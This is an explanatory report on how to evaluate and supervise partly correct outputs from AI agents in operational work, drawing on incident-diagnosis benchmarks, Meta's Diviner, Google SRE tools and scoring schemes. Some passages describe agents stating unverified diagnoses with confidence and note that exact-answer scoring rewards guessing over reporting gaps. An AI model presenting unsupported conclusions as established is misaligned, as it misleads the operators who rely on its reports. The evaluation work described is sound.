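# Evaluating and supervising partly correct outputs from AI agents in operational work

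## What a partly correct output is

A partly correct output has at least one part that helps the task and at least one part that is missing, wrong or unsupported. AI agents now do part of the routine work of organisations, such as diagnosing cloud service failures, sorting security alerts, answering customers, drafting clinical messages and reconciling accounts, and their outputs are often partly correct. For example, an agent may name the failing service correctly but give the wrong reason for the failure, or deliver a financial model in which one payroll line is wrong but the formulas around it are sound.

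Discarding a partly correct output wastes work that may have saved an hour, but accepting all of it lets the mistake through. Whether there is a sensible option in between depends on how the output is wrong and what happens to it next.

### Agents, operators and what an agent may do with its result

The AI developer Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and defines one as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or calling other software. In *trustworthy agents*, Anthropic emphasizes that an agent directs itself, unlike a chatbot, by repeatedly planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, adds that an agent keeps track of its state between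 steps. The common element is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, queries or commands. The operator is the person or team that runs the service and uses the agent's output, such as the engineer on call to respond to failures.

One reason partly correct outputs are so common is that agents work in several steps. Each step depends on what the agent found in earlier ones, so one misreading halfway through can lead to a wrong conclusion even when a dozen other observations are accurate.

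An agent may advise, leaving any action to a person; prepare an action, such as a drafted configuration change, that waits for a person's consent at what engineers call an approval gate; or carry out the action itself. Bilal and colleagues describe this progression as a ladder and define each rung by the tools the agent can use to read, the tools it can use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. They treat proposing a change and applying it as separate permissions, so an agent can have the first without the second.

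The consequences of a mistake depend on how directly the agent acts. When an agent gives advice, a person sees the mistake before it can affect the service, but when the agent acts directly, the mistake affects the service first. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 records and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that come close to changing configurations or running their own closed loop.

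### An invented example: the failing checkout

In this invented incident, a team at an online shop deploys a new version of its checkout service at 14:00. At 14:10 payments begin to fail, and the on-call engineer asks an agent to investigate. A few minutes later the agent reports that the checkout service is failing, that the failures began at 14:10, that the deployment at 14:00 caused them, and that the team should roll back to the previous version.

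The service and timeline are right, but the cause is wrong. Checkout identifies itself to the payment provider with a credential, a kind of digital key, which expired at 14:10. The provider has refused every request since. The previous version of checkout uses the same credential, so a rollback would not fix payments.

It was reasonable for the checkout agent to suspect the deployment. Bilal and colleagues use a similar example, in which a service slows down after a routine deployment. Their agent also starts by retrieving recent changes and may end by proposing a rollback, but in between it runs a few queries to distinguish between competing explanations, which the checkout agent did not do.

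A partly correct output can succeed at one stage of incident response and fail at another. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an incident into detection, triage (judging severity and sending the problem to the right team), diagnosis and mitigation. The checkout output serves triage well, since the right team now has the problem. It fails at diagnosis because it does not give the root cause, the specific mechanism that produced the failure. It also fails at mitigation, the action that stops or reduces the harm. An output can fail at diagnosis and still succeed at mitigation, because a rollback can end an outage that nobody has explained. The rollback would have ended this outage if the new version had been at fault.

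### Kinds of partial correctness

Small changes to the agent's finding turn the checkout case into each of the main kinds.

If the agent had named only the service and the timeline, its output would have been incomplete but not false. It would still have given the engineer a useful direction, meaning a finding that correctly narrows the investigation without naming the exact cause. The agent could mark the gap by adding that the evidence does not establish the cause. An unmarked gap is riskier because a reader can mistake an omission for a finding. For example, a list of affected services that leaves out refunds looks the same as a list for an incident in which refunds still work. An output can also look finished when it is incomplete. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, one agent was required to build a daily model but delivered a monthly approximation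 over 120 months.

The original checkout output is partly correct in a different way, because it named the right area but the wrong cause. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, measured how often this happens. They created 754 faults in two demonstration applications, a shop called OnlineBoutique and a booking system called TrainTicket, and recorded the state of the system each time. Eleven language models, each working as an agent, then investigated the same recordings. A correct diagnosis had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 found the right component in 86% of cases and got both parts right in 68%, so in about 18% of cases it found the right component but gave a wrong fault type or none. For GLM-5.1 the share was about 10%.

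An agent can also give the right type of fault but name the wrong component or none, as Qwen3.5-Plus did in about 15% of cases on TrainTicket. A database failure, for example, shows up in the logs of services that depend on the database, and an agent can mistake the service that reports the error for the one that causes it. For an engineer, this may well be the worse mistake, because it sends the investigation to the wrong team. Researchers injected a single fault in each case, and GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, so these shares show that the pattern is common but don't give a rate for agents in use today.

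An output can also be correct when the agent's evidence is not enough to support it. For example, the checkout agent could have answered "expired credential" because the logs showed refused sign-ins, without ever looking up the expiry date. The answer would be correct, but the same logs would also fit a revoked credential, a mistyped one or a fault at the provider. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 reached the correct diagnosis without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on OnlineBoutique and 29.4% on TrainTicket, close to half of its correct diagnoses. They then read 100 such investigations, from three models, to see whether their evidence requirements were too strict. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a telling log entry or event without tracing its source. In 22%, the evidence still fitted more than one explanation, and in only 5% had the agent proved the diagnosis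 by a valid route that the benchmark did not list.

In one worked case, a sign-in service on TrainTicket could not reach its database, and the agent correctly reported that the service was using an invalid port, 34001. The agent had confirmed that nothing answered at that address but had not looked up the port the database was listening on, 3306. An engineer reading this output would know that the setting is wrong but not what to replace it with. In another case, the agent correctly attributed a slow product catalogue to an artificial delay in the code without opening the code.

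*MBABench* (2026), the predecessor of the spreadsheet test above, reports a purer case of luck in a finance task. The agent departed from the required method but still got the expected number because the quarterly values it used happened to be close together. With other inputs, the same spreadsheet could easily be wrong, and comparing the final figures would not have revealed the flaw.

An output can also be sound except for one wrong detail. The checkout agent might find the expired credential, confirm the date and recommend renewal, but give the identifier of a different credential. Or it might give the expiry time as 15:10 because it mixed up two time zones. Both errors are confined to one line, but the wrong time is a nuisance, while the wrong identifier leads the engineer to renew a working key and leave the expired one in place. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to the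 harm it does. The agents in *MBABench-2.0* made this kind of error when they built a payroll with two payments a month and paid the full monthly salary each time. The formulas in such a model can all be correct while the wage bill is double what it should be.

This kind of error deserves attention because better models still make it. *MBABench-2.0* compared twelve agents built on Claude and GPT models with eight built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen. The Claude and GPT agents got the final calculation wrong on fewer tasks. Misreadings and poor professional judgment accounted for 85% of their erroneous attempts, and mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet for 13%. For the other eight agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer construction errors, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. A well-built model of the wrong payroll is often harder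 to notice than a broken formula, so if the pattern holds outside finance, the mistakes that remain in agents' work will be increasingly hard to spot from its appearance.

The last kind of partly correct output is a sound diagnosis with a harmful recommendation. The checkout agent correctly identifies the expired credential but advises the team to revoke every payment credential and issue new ones. Refunds and subscriptions, which were working, would then fail too. A reader who has just confirmed the diagnosis may be less inclined to examine the advice.

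These kinds overlap. The original output gives both a wrong cause and unhelpful advice, and an unsupported answer often comes from an incomplete investigation that happened to reach the right answer.

### Whether the good part can be used

An operator who knows the kind of error still has to decide what to do with the output. That decision depends mostly on whether the good part can be separated from the bad part, whether the reader can see the error, and whether an action based on the output can be undone.

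The correct parts of an output can be kept only if they don't depend on the wrong parts. In the original checkout output, the service and the timeline don't depend on the cause, so the engineer can keep both while rejecting the cause. The rollback does depend on it, because the cause is its only justification. Errors spread further in a spreadsheet. The doubled salaries feed into total costs, profit, cash and tax, so one wrong assumption makes most of the summary page wrong. Nobody can use that page until someone has corrected the assumption and recalculated the model.

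How visible a flaw is depends on the output and on what the reader can check it against. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of reasoning failures in root cause analysis, gave its annotators a checklist that readers can also use. The annotators compared timestamps and marked any cause dated after its effect. They marked mechanisms that neither the system's known connections nor its alerts supported. They also asked whether the evidence was sufficient, including whether it could distinguish between explanations. The checkout output passes the timestamp check, because the deployment came ten minutes before the failures, and its mechanism is plausible, since new versions do break things. It fails only the evidence check, because nothing in it favours the deployment over any other event around 14:10. A hurried reader will find that kind of flaw the hardest of the three to notice,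 because noticing it means thinking of an explanation that the output does not mention.

A team can reverse a rollback by deploying the new version again, but it cannot recover the orders that customers abandoned while the rollback ran and payments kept failing. Even reversible actions take time, and delay causes most of the damage in an outage. Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. The estimate covers only one provider's customers, relies on classifications by Anthropic's own model, and gives extra weight to software work, which involves long runs of small edits. It is a poor guide to customer service, where the job is to send messages.

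The table applies the three questions to the five versions of the checkout output.

| What the agent returns | Can the good part be separated? | Is the error visible? | Can acting on it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and timeline, no cause | Yes, all of it is usable | Yes, the cause is plainly absent | There is no action to undo |
| Deployment as the cause, with a rollback | Yes, service and timeline stand alone | Only to someone who checks the credential | The rollback can, the lost orders cannot |
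| Expired credential, expiry date never checked | The answer is usable as a lead to confirm | Only if the output shows which checks the agent ran | Yes, an unnecessary renewal does little harm |
| Expired credential, wrong identifier | Yes, once someone finds the slip | Only against the list of credentials | Yes for a renewal, perhaps not for a deletion |
| Expired credential, advice to revoke all credentials | Yes, the diagnosis stands alone | To a reader who knows what else uses them | No, the team must replace each one |

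The correct answer that the agent never verified and the incorrect answer about the deployment look much alike to the engineer who reads them, because both are stated confidently and fit the symptoms. To tell which is correct, the engineer has to check evidence outside the output.

The answers differ for other kinds of work. In an invented case from security monitoring, an alert reports a night-time sign-in from abroad. The agent correctly identifies the account, time and address, concludes that the employee is travelling, and closes the alert. But someone has stolen the employee's password. An analyst could easily separate the correct facts from the wrong conclusion, but a closed alert leaves the queue, so an analyst may never read it. Reopening the alert takes a second, but does nothing about the files the intruder has copied in the meantime.

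In customer service, the person reading an agent's answer is often the one least able to check it. Suppose a customer asks about returning headphones, and the agent gives the correct address and refund but states a return period of 60 days when the shop allows 30. The customer has no reason to doubt one figure in a helpful message. The shop can send a correction, but it cannot unsend the email (Anthropic's example of an irreversible action), and the customer may already have planned around the longer period.

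In accounting, errors can also carry forward, because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. If an agent enters a supplier's $400 invoice twice in January, the books will overstate what the company owes by $400 at the end of January, February and March, even if every later entry is correct. If the agent repeats the mistake every month, the overstatement reaches $2,400 by the end of June. An accountant can correct the entries later, but a lender may already have read the incorrect reports.

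Tests on real books suggest that this worry is justified. In 2025, Penrose Labs, a research team in New York, built a benchmark called AccountingBench from a year of a real company's financial data. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the results suggested that popular models were not suited to doing such work accurately. The accounting firm GMA CPA, citing the same study, warned that small errors in closing the books can compound. More recently, DualEntry, which sells accounting software and so has an interest in the results, tested 19 models on 101 accounting workflows. The best reached 77.3%, as Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported. In a later test, which DualEntry describes in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), no model scored above 85%. The company's example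 of a typical error is a reconciliation that becomes slightly less accurate every month until someone catches it. The percentage of tasks done correctly does not measure that drift, because an error that spreads through six months of accounts counts the same as one that does not spread.

### How common human checking is

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of whether people check agents' outputs. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot. Asked how they evaluate their agents, 74% named human-in-the-loop evaluation, in which experts, operators or end users check outputs for correctness, 52% named a language model as a judge, and 42% named fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods,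 and 39% combined human evaluation with a language model judge.

Only 31 people answered that question, and 23 of them (74%) reported that their team uses human evaluation during development or in production. The figure does not measure the share of outputs that a person has read. Respondents could choose several methods, so their answers do not show which one they rely on most, and the abstract goes further than the data when it reports that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation.

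In one team interviewed, an agent for keeping services running recommends actions and engineers carry them out. In another, an agent that diagnoses incidents has read-only access to systems. It writes bug reports and proposes plans, and engineers decide what to do. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also used people to check outputs. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. They therefore see a plausible mistake that scores high only if it falls in the sample. The checkout output might well score high because its timeline is tidy.

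Pan and colleagues also asked how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, and 60 people answered. 68% of agents run at most ten steps according to the abstract, or fewer than ten according to the findings section, and 47% run fewer than five. Short runs limit how long an agent can act on a misreading before someone has a chance to catch it. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks and ask readers not to treat the numbers as fixed rates. The numbers are also about a year old, and agents have been given longer tasks since.

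Anthropic's data from late 2025 to early 2026 show a similar pattern, measured by tool call. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some form, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give their agents more freedom. The company cannot see what its customers do with a result afterwards, so someone may still have reviewed some of the calls without visible involvement later.

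## What counts as success when an output is useful but not fully right

The strictest standard for judging an agent's output accepts only the exact answer, such as the root cause of a failure. The checkout agent fails by that standard because it blamed the deployment. An agent that ruled out the deployment and reported that the payment provider was refusing checkout's credential would also fail, even though the engineer could then probably find the expiry date within minutes. A wider standard counts an output as a success if it helps the person or system that has to act next.

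### The argument for the wider standard

The argument has two premises.

Premise 1: An operational output feeds a later decision, and its value lies in what it does for that decision.

Premise 2: A partly correct output can improve the decision.

Conclusion: An output does not have to be exact to be valuable.

Incident response supports the first premise well, because the most urgent decision often doesn't require knowing the root cause. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large services running), tells engineers in a major outage to resist the instinct to hunt for the cause. They should first get the system working as well as they can, for instance by diverting traffic from a broken cluster. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes the same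 order of work. Google's engineers pick from a fixed list of standard mitigations, such as a restart, a rollback, extra capacity or moving traffic elsewhere, often before anyone knows what broke. To choose one, an engineer needs to know roughly where the fault is, but not necessarily which line of code caused it.

An agent can save an engineer time without finding the cause of a fault. Suppose the fault is equally likely to be in any of eight subsystems, and each takes ten minutes to check. An engineer who checks them in random order needs 45 minutes on average to find it. If the agent correctly narrows the search to two subsystems, the average falls to 15 minutes.

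Ruling out possible causes helps in the same way. Google describes an investigation into an app on its hosting platform that had become almost ten times slower. Such slowdowns usually come from a surge in traffic or a change to the system. The engineers ruled out a surge because the slowdown had lasted for days, and they ruled out a change because nobody had released anything on the Saturday it began. They still didn't know the cause, but they no longer had to investigate the two most likely ones.

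Decision theorists call the benefit of knowing something before a choice the value of information. Imperfect information can have value, as in the calculation, and even perfect information can have none if it comes too late or would not have changed the choice. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta uses to diagnose failures in its recommendation and ranking systems. The paper treats speed as part of quality because a correct diagnosis that arrives after mitigation does little for the response.

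In a recent subset of about 100 incidents, Diviner produced its first useful hypothesis after a median of 7 minutes. It took about 15 minutes to reach a final conclusion across completed investigations. Meta now also starts the agent on early alerts, before symptoms are bad enough to open an incident. In matched incidents, this made the output available roughly half an hour sooner at the median.

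### Wrong leads, hindsight and vagueness

One objection to the wider standard is that wrong leads waste time. In the example with eight subsystems, an engineer who first checks the wrong two needs 55 minutes on average, ten more than without the agent. Since a correct lead saves 30 minutes, the agent saves time overall if it is right more than one time in four, which is how often a random pair would contain the fault. But this holds only if the engineer drops a wrong lead after checking it once. An engineer who finds the lead convincing may keep investigating it, or may roll back a healthy release. If each wrong lead adds 40 minutes instead of ten, the agent has to be right about 57% of the time to break even.

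Ghosh and colleagues make a similar point about risk. An unresolved result leaves the engineer investigating, while a plausible but unsupported one can delay the fix. A wrong lead can still help, though. In a simulated outage described by Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, the agent recommended a restart, which failed. It then found that no other job in that part of the infrastructure was failing, which pointed to the program or its configuration, and it traced the fault to a recent configuration change in under two minutes. This is a demonstration by Google staff of a Google product, and few wrong leads fail so quickly or so informatively. The objection is sound, so a team has to subtract the time lost to bad leads from the time saved by good ones, but it still doesn't have to require exact answers.

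Hindsight is harder to deal with. Once someone has found the expired credential, any earlier mention of sign-in errors looks like a useful direction, even if it was one of nine observations in a list. *ARGUS* (2026) tests an agent for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. To guard against hindsight, the researchers fixed a list of the kinds of evidence an experienced engineer would consult in each of ten scenarios before they ran the agent.

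Nobody can prepare such a list for a real outage. Meta assembles its reference answer after the incident, from records that the responders have reviewed, and withholds it from the agent during the investigation. The reference answer establishes which direction was right, so the score measures whether a finding would have helped a reader who followed it, not whether anyone did. Another possible problem is that responders who have read the agent's report may echo it in the records later used as the reference. *ARGUS* adds interviews with six on-call engineers about how useful the agent was and how quickly it got them to a hypothesis they could act on. The interviews are closer to the wider standard, although six people is a small group and hindsight may also affect their memories.

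The last objection is that giving credit for pointing in the right direction rewards vague answers, since a claim like "something is wrong in the backend" is rarely false. Tran and colleagues describe a real case in which a configuration change to a load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across servers) broke file uploads. The model correctly identified file upload as the affected component but blamed a generic problem with a backend service, API or database. Such answers can still get high automatic scores when scoring is based on shared words. Causes are often described as "A due to B", where A is the symptom, and models tend to repeat A from the incident summary and miss B.

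Giving credit for how far an output narrows the search answers this objection. An agent that names all eight subsystems is always right but saves no time. A correct list of six saves ten minutes on average, and a correct list of two saves thirty. Meta's scoring rules follow a similar principle. An output earns no credit for the exact cause if it only restates the symptoms or impact, or names only the affected component. It earns no credit for direction if it makes a broad guess or rules something out without current evidence.

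### How Diviner scores

Diviner has supported several thousand incidents at Meta, several hundred of them severe. A lead agent plans each investigation and hands separate questions to worker agents, which query live systems. Diviner only advises engineers, who decide what to do. After the incident, a language model compares the saved investigation with the reference answer and gives three separate scores, which experts audit.

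An agent scores on exact cause if it finds the root cause, and on useful direction if it narrows the search correctly, whether or not it finds the cause. Groundedness covers the whole investigation as well as the final report. An agent loses marks for unsupported details, contradictions, treating a failed query as evidence, mixing up time ranges and repeating work. An agent that guesses the cause correctly can therefore score well on exact cause but badly on groundedness.

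Ghosh and colleagues report that Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. If every exact diagnosis also counts as a useful direction, as the definitions suggest, then counting useful directions as successes adds about 15% of cases and leaves 40% as failures. Mean groundedness was 80%, which is an average score and does not mean that 80% of reports were free of unsupported claims.

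The percentages also leave out some incidents, because Meta excludes any case that has no reliable reference answer or whose saved investigation has too little detail to inspect. That is reasonable, since nobody can mark a diagnosis against an unknown cause. But incidents that people never explained are probably harder than average, so excluding them probably inflates the agent's success rates. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how many cases they excluded. If they excluded a fifth of all cases and the agent failed on every one, counting those cases would lower the rate for exact causes from 45% to 36% and the rate for useful direction from 60% to 48%.

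Results varied a good deal with the type of failure.

| Cause of the incident | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic, scaling and load | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Slow performance | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| Shortage of capacity or quota | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| Code releases and defects | 40% | 54% | 67% |
| Publishing and managing machine learning models | 38% | 46% | 72% |
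| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% | 66% |
| Experiment rollouts | 25% | 36% | 62% |

The choice of standard matters most for traffic problems. The agent is barely better at these than at code defects when judged by exact cause, but it does as well on them as on infrastructure faults, its best category, when judged by direction. A manager deciding which teams should get the agent first could reach different answers depending on which column they use.

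Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to missing evidence. To diagnose a failed experiment, for example, the agent needs a record of which users were in which version and when. The overall groundedness score of 80% cannot be an average of the eight category scores, because the best category scores 80% and the other seven score between 61% and 74%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from different sets of cases.

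Meta also designed Diviner to return a useful partial report when it runs out of time. During an investigation, the agent records each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and links it to the evidence. The partial report states the gaps and may give a direction, rule out a possibility or recommend the next test. For the checkout incident, it might confirm that the provider has refused payments since 14:10, list the deployment as an unresolved explanation, and suggest checking the credential's expiry date. This report would score nothing for exact cause. If only exact answers counted, the agent would lose nothing by guessing "the deployment" instead. Ghosh and colleagues cite research that finds this incentive in common methods of training and testing models.

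Meta ran a controlled comparison on past incidents to measure what Diviner adds to the underlying model. Claude worked on each incident both as a generic agent and inside Diviner, which supplied stored expertise, workflows and evidence checks. Both versions received the same information from the time of the alert. Diviner raised the mean score for exact cause by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20), to 30%, and cut the average running time by 52%. Its direction score was 5 points higher and its groundedness score 3 points lower, but either difference could be due to chance. These scores are average marks on a different set of incidents, so they are not comparable with the 45% and 60% from daily operation.

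This result is a problem for replacing exact cause with useful direction as the only measure of success. Diviner's extra machinery showed no clear benefit when measured by direction alone. But tracking only exact causes would have meant dismissing the partial findings, so keeping the two scores separate avoids both mistakes.

### The standard depends on who acts next

Google applies a much stricter rule to some of its agents. According to *AI in SRE*, a 2026 Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, a proposed mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the recorded fix in every parameter, including the specific program and version. A proposal to "roll back" without those details gets no credit. The recorded fixes come from on-call engineers. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests what the fix was, and the engineer accepts, changes or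 rejects the suggestion.

The two companies differ mainly because their outputs are used differently. An engineer who reads "roll back checkout" in Diviner's output can look up the last healthy version and consider whether a rollback is safe. The Google rule applies to mitigations that software will carry out, in some cases without prior human approval. These mitigations must specify which program to replace and what to replace it with. If the version is missing, the software can only stop or select one itself, and a wrong selection goes directly into the live service.

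Google relaxes the standard when a person acts next. One of its tools gives the on-call engineer a single credible lead and some steps for verifying it. Another Google agent, AI Operator, chooses mitigations, but when it cannot find the cause, it passes its whole investigation to an engineer, who can continue from there. The investigation may still help the engineer decide where to look next, even though it did not establish what to do.

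Exact matching can also be too strict. An outage often has more than one good remedy, and moving traffic away from a faulty release may stop the harm as quickly as a rollback. If the engineers chose the rollback, the rule as Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it would mark an agent wrong for proposing to move traffic. For an agent with permission to change a live service, a rule that is too strict is probably better than one that is too lenient, because it delays autonomy that the agent may deserve but does no damage to the service.

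Some definitions fall in between. *KRCA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, and counts a diagnosis as correct if it names both the faulty service and the type of failure. The system met that standard in 82% of 483 emergency incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. This figure can't be compared directly with Diviner's 45%, because the companies have different systems and incidents, and Meta requires the specific mechanism. A diagnosis of "checkout, authentication failure" might count as correct at Kuaishou but only as direction at Meta, since engineers could use it to call the right team but not to renew the right credential.

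Whether a partly correct output counts as a success depends partly on whether the next person to act on it can fill in what it lacks. A customer who receives the wrong return period usually cannot correct it. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS) whose instructions reflect this. The agent may answer customers' questions only when it has high confidence based on the documentation. Otherwise, it must refer the question to an on-call engineer and can suggest where to look.

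The same distinction applies in accounting. "The discrepancy is somewhere in March's supplier invoices" helps an accountant who is about to search for it. It is useless to software that posts corrections to the ledger, which needs the account, the amount and the date. Premise 1 fails altogether if the output is itself the final product, such as a report sent to a lender, because the operator has no later decision that a partly correct version could improve.

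### Whether useful outputs shorten incidents

Scores for direction are a stand-in for what operators care about, which is how long the harm lasts. Meta's evidence on this is encouraging but observational. Among teams whose experts had written procedures for Diviner, incidents in which engineers used the agent had about 52% less time between detection and mitigation, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.7% to 57.9%. Engineers also spent about 15% less effort before mitigation. (The 52% cut in running time in the controlled comparison is a separate result that happens to have the same value.)

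The narrow interval accounts only for chance. Teams that adopted the agent may also have had easier incidents, more staff or better monitoring, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. Among teams without custom procedures, the reduction was between zero and about 10%. Ghosh and colleagues read the gap between these teams and those with custom procedures as consistent with the value of written expertise. That is plausible, but teams that can write down how to diagnose their failures may also have failures that are easier to diagnose.

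Google's study has a better design and found a smaller effect. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report an A/B test that compared incidents with and without the feature that gives engineers a single credible lead. The feature reduced the average time to mitigate by 10%. A well-run A/B test assigns incidents at random, so easy ones should not be concentrated in one group. The incidents with the feature include those in which the lead was wrong, so the 10% already accounts for any time engineers lost to wrong leads. The white paper gives neither the number of incidents nor a confidence interval, so readers cannot tell how precise the 10% is.

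The same white paper attributes a reduction of roughly 44% for "supported incidents" to Google's investigation dashboards, which gather the relevant evidence for each incident on one screen. Neither the paper nor the companion post by Malesevic and Heiser, also titled *AI in SRE*, explains how Google calculated this figure. If it comes from comparing incidents that the dashboards support with those they don't, the supported ones were probably the more familiar kinds of failure. The 44% should therefore count for less than the 10%, though it is larger. Ranking the tools by these percentages would also be unsafe, because the tools do different jobs for different incidents.

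The AWS study is weak evidence on whether an agent speeds up ticket resolution, because it had no control group and reports no resolution times from before the agent arrived. D'Antonio and Xie gave the agent to a team of eight engineers who ran a data reporting service. Over 17 weeks it commented on 232 tickets, usually within a minute. They see a downward trend in resolution time, but the weekly averages fluctuate. Automatic alarms took an average of 2.7 days to resolve in the first week, 12.9 in the third and 0.7 in the eighth, then 8.8 in the seventh week of the second phase. Across all tickets in each phase, alarms averaged about 4.2 days in the first and 4.7 in the second, while customer tickets rose from about 7.8 days to 9.6.

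These numbers don't show that the agent failed. The average was more than four days, most of which has little to do with diagnosis, so it would barely have changed even if the agent had saved the engineers half an hour on every alarm. D'Antonio and Xie say they would have preferred to measure the time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system did not record it. The engineers said the agent helped them resolve issues sooner, and they wanted to keep it.

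### Learning from the gap between the answer and the fix

An agent's first answer can be useful after the incident is over, even if it was wrong. The AWS team used these answers to improve their runbooks, the documents that list the steps for handling each kind of problem. When an engineer closed a ticket, a second agent compared the first agent's answer with the engineer's fix. It treated the difference as a sign that something was missing from the runbooks and proposed an edit for an engineer to review.

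The second agent's instructions include an example in which a data load fails. The engineer finds that the records of how the data is divided are corrupt, and rebuilds them. The runbook for failed loads mentions neither the check nor the repair, so the proposed edit would add both, and the next engineer or agent would start with them.

Human review mattered because some suggestions were wrong. In one case, the agent proposed adding a step to check a log file, and a reviewer rejected the edit because that service had no such file. In another incident, the cause was a faulty internal library that no document covered. The agent retrieved a loosely related page on dependency issues, which did not help. The engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing runbook. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, since a mistake there can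 lead it to repeat a bad solution.

It is unclear how much the runbooks improved. They grew by a third, from about 61,000 words to 82,000. Engineers had complained of vague documentation, but the wording scored slightly lower on a rough measure of specificity, which D'Antonio and Xie doubt is very informative. They report 28 edits over the 17 weeks, but their weekly counts add up to 49, with 28 in the first phase alone. Engineers made fewer edits per ticket in the second phase than in the first.

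The method also has a weakness, because a wrong answer does not always mean that a document is missing. The checkout agent might have had a runbook page that told it to check the credentials and not followed it, in which case another page would not help. Meta's process separates these cases. If a diagnostic step is missing, the fix is a new procedure. If the agent could not reach the evidence, engineers repair or add a tool, and if the scoring model was at fault, they revise the scoring rules. Each proposed change to the agent's knowledge or tools has to pass a replay on saved incidents, and the owner of the procedure or tool has to approve it.

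Meta had completed more than 100 rounds of this process, and the owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. Scores for useful direction rose by about 5% across its operational evaluations. Ghosh and colleagues caution that these are early before-and-after figures from a small number of incidents. To show that the updates help, they would need to test the old and new versions on later incidents that weren't used to write the changes.

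## How partial credit is scored

A team has to score each partly correct output to compare agents or to decide whether one is ready for wider use. The scoring rule can affect the score as much as the quality of the output does. Suppose the online shop's team wants four things from the checkout agent: the failing service, the timeline, the root cause and a mitigation that works. The original output gets only the first two right.

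### Four scoring forms

The simplest method is all-or-nothing scoring. An output gets full marks if it meets every requirement and zero otherwise, so the checkout output scores the same as a report that blames the wrong service. The average is easy to interpret, because 30% means that the agent finished 30% of its tasks. It is harder to interpret when the pass mark is lower. *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, counts any score of at least 60% as a pass, so an agent can pass with much of the task undone.

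Checkpoint scoring divides the task into milestones and reports the share that the agent passed. The checkout output passes two of four, so it scores 50%. This score depends on how finely the designers divide the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests web agents on finding information and then organising it. It splits each checkpoint into smaller steps and reports several scores. Suppose a task has two checkpoints of four steps each, and an agent completes all four steps of the first and three of the second. The agent scores 0% on an all-or-nothing basis, 50% for checkpoints completed, and 87.5% for the average share of steps completed per checkpoint.

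Checkpoints can also depend on each other. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), another test of web agents, an agent that fails a prerequisite also fails every checkpoint that depends on it. The shop's team could make "looked up the expiry date" a prerequisite for "named the expired credential", so that an agent that guessed the credential would get no credit for it. This would catch the unverified diagnoses that Wang and colleagues found in *Cloud-OpsBench*. But an agent that confirmed the cause by a route nobody listed could also lose credit. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, avoids this problem by checking only the final state, but a lucky answer then scores the same as a sound one.

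A weighted sum counts some requirements more than others. If the team assigns 0.1 each to the service and timeline and 0.4 each to the cause and mitigation, the checkout output scores 0.2 instead of 0.5. The weights reflect a judgment about what matters, so the team should set them before it sees any results.

The last form of partial credit keeps separate scores, as Meta does for Diviner. It also sets the result to zero if the output fails one chosen requirement, usually avoiding harm, regardless of its other scores.

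*TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, was an early attempt to combine two of these forms. Half of its score comes from checkpoints and half from finishing the task:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In the benchmark's example, an agent manages a short cycle of planned software work. It moves unfinished items to the next cycle (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It copies the code but fails to run a script that measures test coverage (1 of 2). It never shares the summary report (0 of 2) or responds to a manager's feedback (0 of 1). The agent earns 4 of 8 points and F is 0, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.25.

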